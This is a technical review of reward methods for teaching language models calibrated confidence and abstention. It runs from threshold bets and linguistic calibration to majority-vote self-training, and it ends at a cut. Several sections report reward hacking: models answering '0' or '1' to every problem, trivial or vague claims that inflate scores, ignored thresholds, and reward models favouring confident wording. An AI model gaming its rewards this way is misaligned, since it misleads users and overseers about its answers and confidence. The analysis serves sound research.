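A stated confidence is thus equivalent to a set of bets, one for each threshold. A model that states 70% accepts every bet with a threshold below 0.7 and declines the others. The bet at threshold t is worth 2(p − t) on average, so a model with p = 0.6 gains from the bets up to 0.6 and loses on those between 0.6 and 0.7. Those losses add up to 0.01, which is the (q − p)² term in the RLCR formula. A model gains nothing from a deliberate mistake, because every bet on it loses and the best option is to decline them all.

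Weighting some thresholds more than others produces other scoring rules. Tan and colleagues prove that no such weighting rewards deliberate mistakes. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a version of the log score with the reward limited to between −1 and 1.

### Results of averaging over thresholds

Wu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used PPO, except for the log-score version, which was more stable with GRPO. They also tested another measure of confidence, the reward that PPO's second model, the critic, predicts at the end of each answer.

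The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Smoothed ECE is a version of ECE that does not depend on a choice of bins.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights (the RLCR reward), stated | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
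| Log-score version, stated | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| PPO critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward did not reduce accuracy. It also taught the model to do more than lower its average confidence. Stating 39.5% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.24, and the trained model scored 0.16. GPT-5, a much stronger model, barely beat the 0.22 that it would have scored with a constant confidence. The critic had the best calibration, although its training included no reward for stated confidence.

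The evidence for transfer is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. They tested the equal-weights model on SimpleQA without further training and describe its calibration as comparable to that of much larger models. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, so it learned something that applies to factual questions. But it answered only 5.8% of them correctly and had a smoothed ECE of 0.46, which suggests an average confidence of around 50%. By their figures, the model would still have answered at least 40% of the questions incorrectly at a threshold of 0.5. The critic transferred even less well, with a smoothed ECE of 0.67.

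Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, but the reward scored only a combined confidence for the final answer, either the product of the step confidences or the lowest of them. With the product, a model can overstate its confidence in every step and still have a suitably low combined confidence, because ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. Using the lowest confidence gave better results for individual steps, with a smoothed ECE of 0.26 against 0.31 for the product.

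### A model that adapts to the threshold

He and colleagues returned to stating the threshold in the prompt. They also changed the training by removing the division by the standard deviation and multiplying all three payoffs by (1 − t)^b. This factor leaves the break-even probability at t but shrinks the rewards at high thresholds. They raised b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model received the full penalties early in training and penalties of at most 1 by the end.

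The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, using confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

The larger model did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 37 percentage points below the threshold. Its average score of −0.132 was better than the −0.309 of a same-size model trained only for correctness, but it would have scored 0 by abstaining on every question.

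RLCR with a threshold t applied afterwards performed about as well overall as He and colleagues' method. With correct answers scored as 1 − t and wrong ones as −t, the 4-billion-parameter models scored 0.235 with RLCR and 0.214 with He and colleagues' method. The larger models scored 0.236 and 0.261, respectively. RLCR gave coarser control because all its stated confidences were multiples of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 had the same effect. On AIME problems, He and colleagues' model adjusted its abstention rate gradually as the threshold rose in steps of 0.01, which suggests that it had learned more than a few levels of caution.

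### Ignoring the threshold

A model can do well on some measures without following the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and a model is certain of half the answers and has a 50% chance on the rest. If it answers everything, it is right 75% of the time and seems to meet the target, but each doubtful answer loses 1 point on average. He et al. measure overconfidence as the average amount by which accuracy falls short of the threshold, which would be zero for this model. Their correctness-only models had a shortfall of zero on GSM8K simply because they got more than 93% of its problems right.

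Average scores can hide the same fault. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout training, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped, yet they report broadly similar overall scores for every choice of b. To detect a model that ignores the threshold, testers have to compare its decisions on the same questions at different thresholds.

Tests on models without special training give mixed results. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the stated penalties made it best to abstain often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma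 3 27B abstained more at higher thresholds but gave its own confidence too little weight, so that a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

The wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the threshold does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

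A model that already abstains on 91% of questions has little room to abstain more, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also responded very little to the threshold. Moon also told the 12 models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model may therefore fail the test even if it has a good estimate of that probability.

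Moon then used supervised training to teach OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, it should have answered more than at 0.5, but it answered only 17%. Adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. The model had apparently learned to associate particular wordings with caution rather than to compare a probability with the threshold.

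Training on four thresholds, with 50% more examples, removed most of the inconsistency. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but when asked for a short reply, it still answered 93% at 0.75. He et al. trained their model with reinforcement learning on many more thresholds and did not report a comparable test of wording.

Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that raising it won't increase the number of questions answered. Moon did this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, then using questions with known answers to adjust the resulting probabilities. When Moon based the adjustments on the test questions themselves, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon made the adjustments on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the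 models scored worse at 0.75 than if they had abstained on everything.

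## Uncertainty in ordinary prose: rewards based on what a reader believes

Language models give most of their answers in paragraphs. A paragraph may make a dozen claims, and the model expresses doubt about them through wording, such as "I think" or "it may have been". The rewards in the earlier sections can't score such text directly, because they need a stated confidence q or a recognizable abstention. Researchers first got around this by scoring what a reader believes after reading the text.

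### Scoring a reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose a doctor reads a model-written case note and concludes that the patient has a 60% chance of having condition A. The notes are calibrated if 60% of all patients given this forecast have condition A.

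They trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on trivia questions with known answers. Another model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. A reader model then used the paragraph to give a probability to each possible answer to the question. The reward is the log score of that forecast:

reward = ln (probability the reader gives to the true answer)

This is a proper scoring rule, so a paragraph scores highest on average when it leads the reader to the true probabilities. Hedging everything lowers the reward. If a model is 90% sure of one answer and gives another 10%, a paragraph that conveys those probabilities scores −0.33 on average, while one that leaves the reader at 50% on each scores −0.69.

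Since untrained models rarely hedge, Band and colleagues used supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled many paragraphs per request and had a larger model merge them into one, expressing confidence in each claim according to how many samples contained it. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

The reader model gave each candidate answer a separate probability, so the probabilities did not have to add up to 1. A model that assigns equal probability to two answers could therefore raise its reward from −0.69 to 0 by leading the reader to give 100% to both instead of 50% to each. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtracted the difference between the sum and 1, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. In this example the sum is 2, so the penalty is more than 1, which exceeds the 0.69 gain. They also penalized drift away from the supervised model, to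 limit how far training could exploit the reader's mistakes.

Both human and simulated readers made forecasts with clearly lower ECE when they read the trained model's text than when they read text from a model trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The forecasts covered a wide range of confidences, so the model had not simply learned to convey its average accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement also held for science and biomedical questions.

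### Whether a listener accepts the answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reader, a listener model that either accepts or rejects an answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B. The listener saw each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to judge by tone, detail and hedges. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then ranked the four possible outcomes:

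right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

They used the ranking to build about 14,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse response, and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

Five people then judged answers to 100 trivia questions, and the analysis excluded questions whose answers they already knew. The last column is calculated from the other counts and may include abstentions.

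| Mistral-7B | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Others, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After training | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Both versions gave 37 right answers. The trained model misled people about half as often (17 versus 32, a statistically significant drop) because it either sounded less certain when it was wrong or gave no answer.

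The ranking can reward the model for answering wrongly. If the model is unsure and hedges every response to a question, the listener rejects them all, and a wrong response then ranks above a right one. The training doesn't seem to have made the model answer wrongly more often, since its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed about the same.

The trained model also learned to sound authoritative when it was right. For example, it correctly answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor was in December, said it was 100% confident, and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that users may find this tone annoying.

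### A confidence after every sentence

Later methods score individual claims. In the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with retrieved documents and rates it from 0 to 10. (A later section covers the errors of such checkers.) With both numbers divided by ten, and a now standing for the rating, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

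a ln q + (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

This extends the log score from Rewarding Doubt to partly correct sentences. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B separately with GRPO and DPO. The table gives results on WildHallucinations, a set of requests for paragraphs about people, places and other subjects. Each model rated the sentences of a fixed text. The calibration error is a version of ECE for partly correct sentences.

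| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Supervised training only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

The untrained model had a fairly low calibration error, but its confidences were almost useless for ranking correct sentences above incorrect ones. Supervised training fixed the ranking but made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning improved both. With GRPO, replacing the log score with the squared difference raised the Brier score to 0.070, and using the plain difference, which is not a proper scoring rule, raised it to 0.085.

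The ability carried over only partly to short answers. On TriviaQA, the GRPO version had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.86 for Rewarding Doubt, which was trained on TriviaQA.

### Why trivial sentences score best

A score for each sentence's confidence doesn't depend on how much the sentence tells the reader. Suppose a model is writing about a chemist who was born in one of 20 cities, and is 60% sure it was Leeds. The table compares three sentences under three rewards. For the last column, a reader forecasts the birthplace and spreads any remaining probability evenly over the other cities.

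| Sentence and confidence | Log score | Log score plus 1 if true | Log score of reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in Leeds", 60% | −0.67 | −0.07 | −1.85 |
| "Born in a city", 100% | 0 | 1 | −3.00 |
| "Born on the Moon", 0% | 0 | 0 | −3.00 |

The only useful sentence gets the worst log score. The model can raise its average score by leaving that sentence out or by adding trivial ones. Adding three trivial sentences raises the average from −0.67 to −0.17. A bonus for true sentences breaks the tie between the trivial sentence and the absurd one, but it also widens the trivial sentence's lead over the useful one. Only a reward based on the reader's forecast favours the useful sentence, because it rewards information that answers a question.

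The LoVeC reward has a small bonus of this kind for correct sentences. According to the published code, a certainly true sentence with confidence 10 earns 33.1, a certainly false one with confidence 0 earns 31.6, and a sentence with an honest confidence of 5 earns about 27.7 on average. A specific claim must be about 95% likely to be true to earn more than a deliberate falsehood.

### Fewer and vaguer claims in trained models

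Zhang and colleagues looked for reward hacking and found none. Responses shrank only from 134 to 131 words with GRPO, and the variety of sentences and vocabulary barely changed. Their checks did not measure how specific the claims were, but average factual accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. A switch to trivial truths should have raised accuracy much more, and deliberate falsehoods should have lowered it.

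A model that gamed the reward by writing sentences that are easy to rate should do better on its own text than on a fixed one. On WildHallucinations, the GRPO model did slightly worse on its own text, with a Brier score of 0.060 compared with 0.057 on the fixed text (lower is better). It also did worse on its own text on one of the other two datasets, and better on the other. The reward gives the model an incentive to write easy-to-rate sentences, but a single pass through the training data did not produce that behaviour.

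Band and colleagues observed vaguer claims when they asked for biographies, which were not in the training data. Even their supervised model made more accurate claims than the model trained for accuracy, which they attribute to a larger share of less precise claims that still count as correct. For the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the accuracy-trained model gave a birth year and dates for several jobs, while the calibrated model gave no dates but expressed certainty that Byrne had "a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars".

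The vagueness predates reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have caused all of it. Merging many samples into one paragraph may have removed details on which the samples disagreed. The reward does little to restore those details because it depends on only one question per paragraph, and vague sentences about anything else don't lower it. Asking several questions per paragraph would penalize vagueness more.

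LACIE made models decline more questions. Mistral-7B's abstention rate on trivia rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. The untrained model was less accurate on the questions the trained one declined, so the abstentions were at least partly justified. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Versions of Llama 3 already tuned for chat abstained much less, and the rate for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 2.3% to 4.6%.

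### Matching the wording to repeated answers

Another approach matches the model's wording to how consistent its answers are, without checking whether they are correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used supervised training rather than a reward. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and calculated, for each answer, the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. A second model then added a hedge to match that share. For example, a share between 0.55 and 0.7 became "likely", and one above 0.9 became "certain". Finally, they trained the original model on its own hedged answers.

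To test the result, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge how confident the wording sounded. If q is that confidence, the faithfulness of an answer is

faithfulness = 1 − |q − s|

The overall score is the average over ten equally weighted bins of s. For OLMo 2 13B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, whereas prompting the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

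A model can score well by hedging every answer the same way. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for hedges unrelated to the model's confidence, and a model that always sounds certain does get about 0.5. But by the formula, a model that calls every answer "possible" gets about 0.75 if all ten bins contain answers. The trained model varied its hedges from "impossible" to "certain", yet its score of 0.78 is only slightly higher.

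Many of the hedges would also puzzle a reader. The trained model called 34% of its own PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". In one example, when asked who directed a film, it replied that a certain person was unlikely to have directed it. The low share s shows that the model rarely gives this answer, but a reader would take the sentence as evidence that the person didn't direct the film. The accuracy test counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name, whatever the hedge, so it doesn't detect this problem.

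*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by researchers at Yale and Google Research, uses faithfulness as a reward. The model states its confidence in each sentence and gets a higher reward when that confidence is close to the agreement among its samples. Further rewards for correct answers, calibration against the facts and the right format are meant to keep the model from sacrificing these for faithfulness.

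The method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict what share F of its stated confidences are faithful. It measures the quality of the prediction as

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of its group, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. A perfect prediction doubles that part, and a prediction that is off by 0.5 multiplies it by 1.75. The multiplier is close to 2 for most reasonable predictions, so comparing RLMF with standard reinforcement learning doesn't separate the benefit of self-judgment from the benefit of giving faithful responses more weight.

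The models trained on 2,000 PopQA questions. Half were the questions on which the model had rated its own faithfulness highest before training, and half were those with the lowest ratings. The table gives averages over ten datasets and uses a modified faithfulness score.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 31% |
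| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | RLMF, random training questions | 0.76 | 23% |

The last row shows that a faithfulness score can be misleading. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen lost more than half of its accuracy while its faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The Brier score comparing the agreement among its sampled answers with the facts also improved, from 0.31 to 0.18. A model that is often wrong can score well on both measures if it signals that it may be wrong. The drop in accuracy looks like gaming but may have another cause. The experiment doesn't establish why it happened, and Llama's accuracy didn't fall under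 the same conditions. Choosing the questions by the model's self-ratings prevented the drop.

RLMF trains only the confidence numbers. Another model then rewrites the text to express those numbers as hedges, which hardly changes the faithfulness scores. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the hedges are worded, training can't teach the model to exploit how readers interpret particular phrases.

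### Reward models that favour high confidence

Chatbots usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models state higher confidence after RLHF than before, and examined the reward models for the cause.

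They took almost 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two versions of each response, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). They then ran both versions through a reward model called ArmoRM. For the better response in each pair, the high-confidence version got the higher reward 2,884 times and the low-confidence version 89 times. That could be reasonable, since a good response deserves confidence, but the high-confidence version of the worse response also got the higher reward more often, by 2,598 to 374.

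The confidence score could outweigh the quality of the response. ArmoRM ranked the worse response first in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, and in 59% when the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score. The bias was weaker in Tulu 2, a model trained with DPO that can also rank responses. It favoured high confidence on the worse response by 1,755 to 1,222.

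This doesn't prove that people prefer confident answers. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models may be generalizing from other features of the text. Either way, training rewards the chatbot for expressing confidence.

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. The first is to train the reward model further on responses with random confidence scores, so that it gives higher rewards for high confidence on the better response of a pair and for low confidence on the worse one. Compared with standard training, this lowered a Llama 3 8B model's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

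The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged and removes the confidence score before grading the response. If r is the resulting grade and m a running average of recent grades, the new reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (q − 0.5)

High confidence now raises the reward only if the response is better than average. Both corrections lowered ECE on the whole, but neither rewards the model for stating an honest probability. The second correction's formula, like the plain difference |q − a|, is linear in q, so its maximum is always at one end of the scale. If a response is more likely to be one point above average than one point below, stating 100% confidence earns the highest expected reward. The first correction only teaches the reward model which responses should have high confidence and which should have low confidence, with no target in between.

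### Sycophancy and calibration

A reward model that favours agreement with the user could also damage calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested an extreme version of such a reward by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo compared the resulting model with the original Qwen3-8B and with a version that had supervised training on correct trivia answers, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and academic knowledge.

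| Model | ECE | ECE after correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.097 | 0.060 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.037 | 53.9% |
| Trained for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.042 | 54.9% |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Sycophancy training raised ECE by 0.006 over the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), as could the difference from the model trained on correct answers (p = 0.41). The correction in the third column adjusts the probabilities after training, using separate questions. Sahoo argues that sycophancy leaves an error this correction can't remove, because the corrected error was 0.042 for the sycophancy-trained model and 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. But the untrained model's corrected error was higher than both.

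The training may have been too weak. In a check before training, Qwen corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled responses, and the training lasted only 750 steps. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer letters, although the training rewarded confident wording. The model could have learned to sound more certain without any change in those probabilities.

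## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Most of the rewards in earlier sections depend on knowing whether an answer is correct, but answer keys are expensive to write and don't exist for unsolved problems. Several methods instead sample many rollouts on a question, treat the most frequent answer as correct, and reward the rollouts that match it. Training on this reward directly raises self-consistency, the agreement among a model's answers that people use as a measure of confidence.

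### One update, step by step

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call their version self-rewarded training. In each update, the model generates 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each question. Rollouts with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0. The optimizer then adjusts the model as it would if the rewards came from a real answer key. The next update uses rollouts from the changed model, so the majority answers change along with the model.

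Suppose a question gets 20 rollouts, of which 11 (55%) give the wrong answer A and 9 (45%) give the correct answer B. A wins the vote, so under GRPO each A rollout gets an advantage of +0.90 and each B rollout gets −1.11. Scoring against a real answer key would reverse the signs and leave the sizes the same. The update makes A more common, so A tends to win the next vote by a larger margin.

| Share of A | Accuracy | Average reward | Semantic entropy |
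|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

The training curve shows steady progress. If B had started with 55%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 100%. Luck also matters early in training. B would win about 35% of votes among 16 rollouts despite its lower probability, and a few such wins could reverse the direction of training.

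Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition on "model collapse" in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If the reward is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for the rest, gradient ascent drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Their proposition covers objectives with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Such a penalty keeps the probability of A slightly below 1, but the difference is negligible at the usual strength. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient λ multiplies the original odds of A by e^(1/λ). Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which gives a factor of e^1000. Even a coefficient of 1 would raise the probability of A from 55% to 77%.

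### Low entropy and self-certainty

A softer version of the vote rewards each answer by its share of the samples. In the example, A gets a reward of 0.55 and B gets 0.45, for an average of 0.505, so training again makes A more likely. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when all samples agree, which is also when semantic entropy is zero. Methods that reward low entropy over answers therefore have the same optimum. One of them, EMPO, groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

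Self-certainty uses the model's token probabilities instead of a vote. It measures how far the model's prediction of each next token is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

self-certainty = average over tokens of Σ (1/V) ln((1/V) / π(v))

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, π(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is zero for a uniform prediction and has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of two tokens, it would be 0.51 if the model gave one token a probability of 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A model that is already almost certain can therefore keep raising its reward by becoming more certain.

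### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, without using the answers, on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from older AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested the model on recent AIME problems and on AMC, an easier competition.

At its peak, accuracy had roughly doubled on all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving gradually.

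The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. After 1,200 steps, the model answered the DAPO problems with a few random tokens followed by "1". Its whole response to a problem about counting perfect squares was the word "espionage" and the answer 1. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, likewise collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

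This failure is worse than the proposition predicts. The proposition implies that the model settles on its most frequent answer to each question, not that it gives the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" earns the full reward without doing any mathematics, even on questions it has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a constant supply of new questions pushes the model towards this shortcut. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model came to answer nearly every problem the same way each time it tried it, but its accuracy did not collapse.

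### Correct working followed by a zero

Zhang and colleagues had warned that a model could earn a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with such a reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

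They print two rollouts from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answers 0. In the other, it derives the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because every other rollout on the same question also gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the model could reason correctly, as it did on these two questions, and still exploit the reward by answering 0.

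Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, another mathematics model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Rewarding self-certainty did worse than voting and led to collapse in every setting. Even the mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps of training on mathematics.

### Agreement rises faster than accuracy

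Training can also go wrong without such obvious signs. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which applies the majority-vote reward to the test questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy improved at first but levelled off around step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and two other test sets.

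| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| True answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

The last row shows how much the model could have gained from correct rewards. It doesn't show how well the model would do on new questions, because the model trained on the test questions with their answers. With majority voting, the model's rollouts agreed almost as much as they could, but only about a fifth of its AIME answers were right, so it must have settled on wrong answers to most of the problems.

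### When the majority is right

If training only taught the model to give its original majority answer to every question, a single answer from the trained model would be as accurate as a majority vote among the untrained model's answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to check this for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

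| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Untrained, vote among 16 | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| Trained by majority vote, one answer | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

The trained model scored slightly lower than the majority vote on AIME and AMC but clearly higher on MATH-500, so it must have learned something that carries over between questions. Training on the 30 AIME problems alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%. This may be because the model learned to finish its working and state a readable answer, which would help on any problem even if many of the majority answers were wrong.

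Liao and colleagues also found that the share of problems on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME. Training also helps less on harder problems. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest.

The model started at a similar accuracy on both levels, so the average accuracy of single answers does not predict whether the method will work. The correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. A correct answer given 26% of the time wins easily if the other 74% is spread over dozens of different mistakes, but loses if most of the rest is the same mistake.

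How much majority voting helps also depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that it barely helped the standard chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. It did help after they fine-tuned the base model on worked-out reasoning, and it helped more if that model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems was not enough.

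### Repairs that keep the vote

The simplest way to prevent the total collapse is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, and that they could find that step with 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with known answers. Early stopping does not undo any wrong answers that training has already reinforced.

Alternatively, the original model can vote once, with its answers kept as a fixed key. Always answering "1" then earns little, because the key no longer changes with the model. In the experiments, this kept training stable and about matched the best accuracy of repeated voting. In the example with A and B, however, the fixed key would still have A as the answer.

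Shafayat and colleagues also tried a curriculum that trains only on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it roughly matched the accuracy from training on the full set with true answers. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from the shortcut. They concede that collapse might still occur with longer training. The curriculum works about as well when the easy problems are chosen by how large a share of the model's answers agree, which requires no answer key. But this selection also keeps problems on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

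Yang and colleagues instead make smaller updates on questions that get very few distinct answers. The model still drifts towards agreement, but more slowly. Together with a better voting method, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, compared with 62.7% using true answers.

### A second view of the same answer

Voting uses only final answers, but the reasoning provides more evidence. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, checks at each step of a rollout which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability. On MMLU, the final answer was the most likely candidate at an average of 82% of steps in correct rollouts, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. The reward is higher for answers that stay the most likely throughout the reasoning.

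During training, this reward continued to identify correct answers more reliably than majority voting did, but the effect on accuracy was small. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.4% before this training, 78.2% with majority voting, 78.4% with CoVo and 78.2% with GRPO on the true answers, so there was little room for the methods to differ.

CoVo's main reward has the same loophole as the vote. It is highest when the model's probabilities favour the rollout's own final answer at every step, so a model that always answers "0", with probabilities that favour "0" from the first line, gets the highest reward on every question. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, which discourages such uniformity, but both parts of the reward come from the model's own probabilities.

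### Checks with outside tools

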